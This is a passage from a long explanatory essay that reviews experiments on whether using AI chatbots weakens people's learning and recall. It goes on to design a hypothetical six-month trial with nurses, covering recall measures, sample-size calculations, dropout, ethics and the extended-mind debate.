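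Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 percent in code they had produced with the chatbot and 67 percent in code they had never seen. They searched their own code in about two minutes on average, the chatbot-assisted code in two and a half and the unfamiliar code in four. After Oertel and colleagues adjusted for task and experience, participants spent about 22 percent less time per error in their own code than in the chatbot-assisted code, though the margin of error means the true difference could be close to zero.

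Each person worked on both programs, so a weaker ability to understand code can't explain the difference. Memory seems to explain much of it. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own program and 34 percent of those they found in the chatbot-assisted one. Each program had four errors, so they found about two from memory in their own code and about one in the chatbot-assisted code. They made up most of that gap by working out what the code did.

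The chatbot also cut the average time people took to write a program from nearly 25 minutes to 14.5. They later spent half a minute longer looking for errors in the programs written with the chatbot and missed slightly more of them. Those missed errors could matter far more than the extra half minute if the program calculates drug doses. The extra ten minutes that people spent writing their own code may also be part of the reason they remembered it better.

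People who used more of the chatbot's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One said that the tests had passed and the rest was "a problem for my future self".

The comparison probably understates the effect of handing over an entire task. The chatbot was a fairly small model run on the researchers' own hardware, and in their trials it had failed one of the three tasks on all ten first attempts. Participants therefore had to correct some of its work, which gave them a reason to read it. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which does more of the work itself. The students who used the agent remembered less about their own code.

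### Ten years of maths problems

These experiments lasted an hour or two at most. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects over several years in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the paper's five authors. The ALEKS records covered 3.2 million occasions between 2015 and 2025 when students worked on a topic.

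The records did not show who had used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because they have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were using AI for their work, they should have started spending less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

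Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, and the youngest pupils, in Grade 5, showed no detectable change. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, because older students do more of their work unsupervised and can use AI more freely. A general change in the platform would probably have affected the youngest pupils too.

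Rismanchian and colleagues calculated the average drop of 27 percent from the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight. The figure would be the same if students had finished one word problem in seven in a tenth of the usual time and done the rest at their usual speed, so it doesn't mean that every student worked a quarter faster.

On placement tests for students entering college, students sped up on word problems by about 12 percent relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but not when it was supervised. If they had simply become more efficient at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

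The same placement tests provide much less evidence about knowledge. That evidence is 6,698 supervised answers to randomly assigned questions, from students who had already taken the test once and had a chance to practise. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. For a question that 60 percent of students used to get right, that would mean a drop to about 53 percent, with a margin of error from 46 percent to just under 60. Universities use the score to place students in courses, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation here than in the online experiments.

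In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that these opposite results rule out explanations other than AI, but two separate causes could produce them. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever they know, so the rise doesn't explain why scores fell under supervision. Many students who took the later tests had missed school during the pandemic. If that harmed their work on word problems more than on graphs, supervised scores could have fallen even if AI had no effect. Scores on the two kinds of problem followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the pandemic explanation, but those data cover only about two years.

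The researchers also could not link study times to test answers, because the two came from different groups of students. They did not follow the same students from before ChatGPT to after it. The later students may have learned less than the earlier ones, but the data do not show that anyone lost an ability.

### One model, two tutors

If using AI in itself eroded knowledge, the assistant's design should not matter much. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two assistants, both built on GPT-4, with nearly a thousand high school students. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in a journal in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

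The experiment took place in maths classes at a school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised it and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes alone, with an assistant similar to ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutor version. For the tutor version, they gave GPT-4 the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

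| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary assistant | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about five percentage points (d of roughly 0.2). With the tutor version, practice scores more than doubled, and exam scores were almost the same as after practice with books alone. The margin of error for that exam result excludes a drop of more than about three points.

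The exams counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try. By the second session, they knew they would have to take the exams without the assistant. People who knew they would lose their list of words made up for it by studying harder, but these students did not fully compensate. Those with the ordinary assistant may not have realised they needed to, because they did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam.

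When students asked the ordinary assistant for the answer, their most common request, it gave the correct one only about half the time. But students who used it did not do reliably worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that students relied on it to solve the problems and so missed the practice. Its mistakes also did not seem to prompt students to learn more, as they might have if students had noticed them and gone back to their books.

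This is good evidence against the claim that AI use by itself erodes knowledge, because the tutor version was also AI and students used it on the same material. It doesn't establish that hints alone made the difference, since the tutor version also had the correct solutions. Staff also kept students from opening other applications, whereas at home a student who gets only a hint can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

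The tutor version avoided most of the harm without improving exam scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary chatbots can improve unaided scores. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

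Some students broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Each test had only five questions, so the advantage was about a third of a question.

The students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Barcaui's ChatGPT users, who scored lower than their classmates, had studied for much less time. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students who used it that way kept their gains on the test a week later, while those who had it write for them wrote better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. As with the developers, though, the students chose how to use it.

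## How to test whether AI reliance erodes recall

The best way to test whether relying on AI erodes recall would be to assign people to use AI or go without it for months, and test their memory before and after. The preprints posted up to November 2026 seem to include no such trial, though a medical or psychology journal may have published one.

Two recent experiments each use part of this design. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science students three short programming tasks and either ChatGPT or ordinary web search for help. The students then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT users scored 41 percent on the first test and 39 percent on the second, while the web search users scored 53 and 52 percent.

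In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) had 30 adults do eight sessions of puzzles, trivia and reading over four weeks, and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Before and after the sessions, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test, including arithmetic and vocabulary. The changes in the two groups' scores did not reliably differ.

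The table compares these experiments with some of the main studies from earlier sections. A baseline here is a test of unaided performance before people used the aid, and old knowledge is anything they knew before the study.

| Study | Who used the aid | Baseline | Same material and time | Knew they would have no aid | When tested | Old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and colleagues, saved and erased facts | Assigned | No | Same facts, time not recorded | Half | Same session | No |
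| Kelly and Risko, online word lists | Everyone | No | Same words, own pace | Half | Same session | No |
| Fellers, reminders | Assigned | No | Yes | Yes | Same session | No |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, GPS | Drivers chose | For 13 of 50 | Use varied widely | GPS not on offer | Twice, three years apart | No |
| Barcaui | Assigned | No | Same set of topics, 3.2 hours against 5.8 | No | After 45 days | No |
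| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Assigned | Yes | Same problems, own pace | Not until it happened | Same session | Fractions |
| Contractor and Reyes | Assigned | Yes | Same reading, up to 35 minutes | First test only | Same session and a week later | No |
| Bergh and Vassar | Assigned | No | Same tasks | Knew of a follow-up | Same session and 48 hours later | Some general programming |
| Benítez and colleagues | Assigned | Yes | Same tasks, different times | ChatGPT not on offer | After four weeks | Vocabulary |

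None of these studies measured how much people could memorise when warned of a test, before and after a long period of AI use. None checked whether AI users had forgotten particular facts they once knew. The study by Benítez and colleagues comes closest, but none of its four tests required people to learn something new and recall it later. The people with ChatGPT also used it for only four to eight hours in total during the sessions.

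Researchers have run longer trials of chatbots for other purposes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five that lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) tracked students' retention for seven weeks, but all the students had begun with AI and the groups differed only in how they practised afterwards.

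*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) includes recall among the abilities that may weaken with sustained AI use, and says that evidence for such effects is growing. Its example is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded, but expertise involves much more than recall, so this doesn't establish that their recall declined. *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* (Wilson, Goodge and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, and says that researchers still lack a method for measuring AI's short-term or long-term effects on memory.

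### Recall with and without a warning

Suppose experimenters recruit several hundred nurses and randomly assign half to use an AI assistant for reading, writing and studying for six months. The other half, the controls, don't use one. At the end, both groups take two recall tests on lists of unfamiliar drug names.

For one list, they know from the start that they will have to recall the names without help. The share they recall is W, for "warned". They save the other list and expect to have it during the test, but the experimenters withhold it. The share they recall from that list is E, for "expected". Two calculations follow:

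offloading cost = W − E

relative change in W = (W at the end − W at the start, for AI users) − (W at the end − W at the start, for controls)

The offloading cost is the gap Kelly and Risko measured. A negative relative change in W means AI users have lost some ability to memorise, even when they know they have to.

Subtracting the control group's change matters because scores can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In Benítez and colleagues' experiment, the ChatGPT users and the controls both improved on two of the four tests, probably because they had taken them before, and both did worse on vocabulary. Without the control group, ChatGPT might have seemed to cause both the gains and the decline.

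The figures in the next table are invented. W starts at 0.46 (about nine words out of 20) in both groups, and the table shows two possible outcomes for the AI users.

| Group | W at the start | W at the end | E at the end | Offloading cost | Relative change in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 | |
| AI users, if ability holds | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
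| AI users, if ability declines | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

If the AI users' ability to memorise is intact, they can learn a list about as well as ever, but they make less effort than the controls when they expect to have the list later. If their ability has declined, they recall two fewer words out of 20 even when they know they will have to remember them. E is 0.22 in both cases, so an experimenter who gave only a surprise test could not tell which had happened.

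The drop in recall from offloading would also be misleading by itself, because it is smaller in the AI users whose ability has declined (0.14) than in the controls (0.17).

The example has no starting value for E because the experimenters can't safely measure it twice. In the Santa Cruz experiments, people who had found saving unreliable stopped showing the effect. Likewise, a nurse whose list disappears in January probably won't trust the next one in July.

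Both groups should also practise with the same kind of saved list before the experimenters withhold one. If the AI users expected their assistant and the controls expected a sheet of paper, a difference in E might only mean that people trust one more than the other. Half of each group should take the warned test first and the other half second, so that tiredness does not lower one score more than the other.

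### Making the warned test fair

A low W is evidence of lost ability only if people are trying, and Liu and colleagues' participants had little reason to try. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with 30 prizes of $100. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment that also rewarded correct answers after the AI assistant was removed, including on one factual recall question.

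Payment may not fully solve the problem, because people who are used to instant answers may find memorising more tedious than they once did. The experimenters could offer a randomly chosen half of each group five times as much per word. If the larger reward closed most of the gap between AI users and controls, the AI users would have been less willing to make the effort rather than less able to remember.

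Everyone also needs the same time to study. If the nurses set their own pace, an impatient nurse might score badly because they clicked through the list.

The warning is easy to give. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an online experiment from August 2026 in which researchers told people before they began that they could use an AI assistant while practising fractions but not in the test that followed. A control group had no assistant. The experiment lasted a single session and tested arithmetic, but the same warning would work in a test of recall for a list of drug names.

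### Facts that people used to know

A nurse could keep her ability to memorise and still forget doses she once knew by heart. To detect this, the experimenters need a record of what each nurse knew at the start. They could ask her for 100 common doses, ask again a few days later, and keep the ones she got right both times, which would remove most of the lucky guesses. After six months they would ask for those doses again. If the AI users had forgotten more of them than the controls, the likely reason would be that they had stopped recalling doses from memory at work.

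Speed of relearning shows whether anything remains of a dose that she can no longer recall. Ebbinghaus expressed this as a saving:

saving = (tries needed the first time − tries needed to relearn) / tries needed the first time

Nobody knows how many tries a nurse needed to learn a dose ten years ago. To estimate that number, the experimenters could mix doses she has forgotten with equally difficult ones she never knew, and count how many tries she needs to learn the new ones. If she needs five tries to learn a new dose and two to relearn a forgotten one, the saving, or reduction in tries, is 60 percent.

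A large saving would mean that much of her old knowledge was still there and that a short refresher course might restore it. If there were no saving, she would be learning the dose as if for the first time.

The new doses also provide a second check on ability. If AI users need more tries than controls to learn doses that nobody in the trial knew, they have become slower learners, and they would relearn old doses slowly even if they had forgotten no more than anyone else.

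### New material, tested twice

The drug names in the warned test are unlike what people usually learn with an assistant. Near the end of the six months, the experimenters would also have the nurses study an unfamiliar topic, such as a new class of antibiotics, to find out whether AI users learn less from ordinary study or forget what they learned faster.

Half of each group, chosen at random, should study the topic with AI and half should study it from documents. If the AI users all studied with AI and the controls all studied without it, a gap in their scores could come from the tool they used in that session or from the previous six months of using or avoiding AI. The controls assigned to AI would have to use it for an hour or so, which is unlikely to matter.

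The experimenters would record what appeared on each nurse's screen and test only the facts that every nurse had seen. Some nurses should study for a fixed hour and others for as long as they like, because people often stop sooner when they have a chatbot.

The experimenters would then test the nurses on a random half of the facts that day and on the other half six weeks later. If nurses who studied with AI score lower on the first test, they learned less. If the gap widens by the second test, they probably also forgot faster.

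Asking the same questions twice would spoil this comparison, because recalling a fact helps people remember it. Bergh and Vassar did this, which may be one reason scores fell by only a point or two in 48 hours. The 12-point gap on their first test is good evidence that the ChatGPT users had learned less about their own programs. The second test adds little evidence about forgetting, since everyone had practised recalling the answers on the first.

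A difference in forgetting is hard to measure. Contractor and Reyes tested students again a week later with new questions. The October 2026 version of their paper revises the AI group's lead to 7.2 percentage points on the day and 3.9 points a week later. The AI users may have forgotten faster, but with 211 students the drop in their lead could easily be due to chance.

Forgetting is also hard to compare when people start from different scores. Suppose one group falls from 80 percent to 60 and another from 40 to 30. The first has lost twice as many points, but each has lost a quarter of what it knew. The experimenters could avoid this by having some of the nurses study until each could recall, say, 15 facts out of 20. Any gap six weeks later would have to come from forgetting.

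After each recall test, the nurses should answer multiple-choice questions on the same facts, which may reveal memories that they failed to retrieve.

### Equal reminders for facts and sources

The trial could also test the claim that people remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. In the 2011 experiment, students got a reminder of the subject when they had to name the folder, but not when they had to recall the statement. A fairer test would name the subject in both questions, for instance "What did you read about penicillin allergy?" and "Where did you read it?" Half of the nurses would answer the question about the source first, because Nagam's pupils recalled far fewer statements right after naming the folder.

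When asked where to find a fact, the nurse should have to name the guideline it came from or pick out the conversation in which the assistant told her. "I'd ask ChatGPT" can't count as correct, since it would do for nearly every question. A nurse who has forgotten the fact but can go straight to the guideline has the directory Wegner described. If she can recall neither the fact nor its source, she has learned less.

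### A retest after weeks without AI

AI users might do badly on the warned test because they have got out of the habit of memorising. To find out, the experimenters would ask both groups to go without AI for four weeks after the final tests, then give them another warned test. They would retest the controls because everyone improves a little with practice.

If the AI users caught up, their earlier loss of ability was real but temporary, which is far less alarming than a lasting one. If they were still behind, the loss would be more lasting, though four weeks is too short to show that it is permanent. The nurses could also try to recall the old doses again, but they might have relearned some by using them at work, so any improvement would not show how well they learn new material.

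### How many people the trial needs

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Dividing 15.7 by the square of d gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size d at the usual 5 percent threshold. (The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-curve values for the 5 percent threshold and the 80 percent chance.) The d of 0.68 that Barcaui found requires about 34 people per group, and a d of 0.2 requires about 392.

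Studies should be large enough to detect a small effect, a d of 0.2. In Kelly and Risko's online experiments, the proportion of words recalled had a standard deviation of roughly 0.22, so a d of 0.2 is a little under one word in a list of 20. Few people would notice so small a loss in themselves, but it could matter if hundreds of millions of people had it. The relative change of −0.11 in the invented example would be a d of about 0.5, which takes only 63 people per group to detect. Benítez and colleagues had 15 per group, enough to reliably detect only a d of about 1.0, so their result can't exclude even a fairly large decline.

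Adjusting for baseline scores can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, the adjustment cuts that number roughly in half.

Dropout raises the required enrolment further. Barcaui lost 29 percent of the students over 45 days. At that rate, the experimenters would have to enrol about 554 people per group, or 1,108 altogether, to finish with 392 per group.

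A six-month trial may well lose more people than a 45-day one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 37 percent of whom answered again about a year later. At that retention rate, the trial would need to enrol around 1,057 people per group. Contractor and Reyes kept 97 percent of their students for a week, partly by paying $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both. A longer trial should probably also save most of its payment for the end.

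Enrolling more people makes up for the number who drop out but doesn't correct the bias that dropout can cause. If nurses who found the memory tests humiliating left the AI group, the scores of those who remained would make AI look harmless. In each group, the experimenters should compare the starting scores of participants who left with those of participants who stayed.

A third group would also be useful, with an assistant that could retrieve a nurse's own notes but not write, summarise or explain anything. Margondai and colleagues want long-term studies to distinguish people who use AI to store information from people who use it to compose their work. Adding the third group would require another 554 people, assuming 29 percent drop out.

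### Controls who use AI anyway

The trial depends on a difference in AI use that would be hard to maintain for six months. When Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, more than 80 percent of students at the college already used AI. Many people now see AI summaries above their search results without asking for them. Barcaui did not check for such use but suggests that later researchers at least ask participants about it afterwards.

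The AI group may not follow instructions either. In Contractor and Reyes's laboratory, only about 70 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. In the Character.AI survey, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second time had stopped using chatbots.

If some people in the AI group don't use AI, or some in the comparison group do, the difference between the groups will be smaller than AI's effect on the people who use it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, permission to use AI raised the share of students using it by about 66 percentage points. If AI lowered its users' recall by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with the same overlap would show a difference of about 0.13 between the groups. Detecting that would take about 900 people per group, or nearly 1,300 if people dropped out at the rate they did in Barcaui's study.

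The main analysis should compare everyone by assigned group, including those who broke the rules. Excluding them could bias the comparison, because controls who manage six months without AI may be unusually determined, and determined people may do better on memory tests. The experimenters can separately estimate the effect on those who followed their assignment, as Contractor and Reyes did.

Recruitment is another problem, because anyone who has used AI daily since 2023 may already have suffered whatever recall loss it causes. If the trial recruited such people and had half of them stop, AI users' scores might stay level while the controls' scores rose. The relative change in W would still be negative, but it would measure recovery and miss any damage that six months without AI could not undo. People who have never used AI would give a cleaner test, but there are fewer of them every year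 and they may be unusual in other ways.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. A nurse might ask it for more explanations and fewer finished answers than she would in private, and so learn more than she usually does.

### What researchers may ask of people

The experimenters would have good reason to suspect that six months of heavy AI use could harm the nurses assigned to it, so they should decide in advance how large a fall in W would stop the trial, and test some of the nurses halfway through. Going without AI could also hurt the controls if colleagues with an assistant finished their work sooner. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that 62 percent of its control group wanted to try the assistant when the researchers offered it at the end. It would be fair to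 make the controls in this trial a similar offer after the retest.

Nobody should have to recall a real patient's dose for an experiment, so the rules on AI use would have to exempt safety checks at work, and the tests would have to take place away from the ward. Measuring E also requires a small deception, because the nurses must believe they will have their lists. The experimenters could warn them at enrolment that some instructions may be misleading, and explain the deception afterwards.

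A six-month record of people's questions to an assistant would include health worries, family quarrels and details about patients. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share, and recommend asking for consent again as a study goes on. For this trial, it might be enough to keep only the times and subjects of the questions.

### Whether unaided recall is the right standard

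Some philosophers would object to testing people without their AI assistant. Wilson and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a memory impairment who writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. On this view, researchers would learn little about what Otto knows in ordinary life by testing him without it.

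The argument that an aid can extend a person's memory requires the aid to be reliably available, quick to use, trusted, and accepted by the person in the past. The web arguably didn't qualify because finding things took too long. Wilson and colleagues think AI assistants may increasingly meet all these conditions. However, they also suggest that an assistant that remembers for someone without her doing anything is more like harmful offloading than an extension of her memory.

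Margondai and colleagues think AI doesn't meet the trust condition. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, but assistants can give wrong answers that sound confident, so people ought to check them. To check a dose, a nurse has to remember roughly what a normal one is. Otherwise she won't notice if the assistant's answer is ten times too high.

They also point to calculators, another aid that is nearly always available. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved pupils' skills. This gives reason to doubt that every aid weakens its users, but pupils with a calculator still have to work out which calculation to do, and an AI assistant can do that for them too.

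Margondai and colleagues propose testing people alone where the unaided skill matters and together with AI where it doesn't. This is sensible because a large loss of unaided recall may barely change overall performance when AI is almost always available. Suppose an assistant is available 99 percent of the time and its users then answer 95 percent of questions correctly. Their overall score is 94.5 percent if they can answer 46 percent without it and 94.3 percent if they can answer only 22 percent without it, a difference of about one answer in 400.

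It is reasonable to look up the capital of Mongolia instead of remembering it. But in a cardiac arrest, the dose of adrenaline may be the only fact that matters, and there may be no time to look it up even when the phone works. Margondai and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for any skill people want to keep, just as pilots practise flying by hand. A hospital could list the few dozen facts that its nurses must know unaided and let them look up the rest.

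The trial could also measure performance with the assistant. The nurses would use it to answer a set of questions, and the experimenters would plant errors in some of its replies. This would show whether people who remember less also miss more errors. If they do, unaided recall matters even for someone who always has the assistant available.

People will still disagree about how much convenience is worth. A nurse, for example, may be happy to forget every phone number she knew. Denton and colleagues note that what people prefer in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, and that cultures differ on what is good for people.

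That disagreement is mostly about E. A low E may be a sensible choice for someone who can count on her assistant. A fall in W is harder to defend as a choice, because W measures what she can remember when she has decided she needs to. She relies on that ability when she wants to learn the names of a ward full of new patients.
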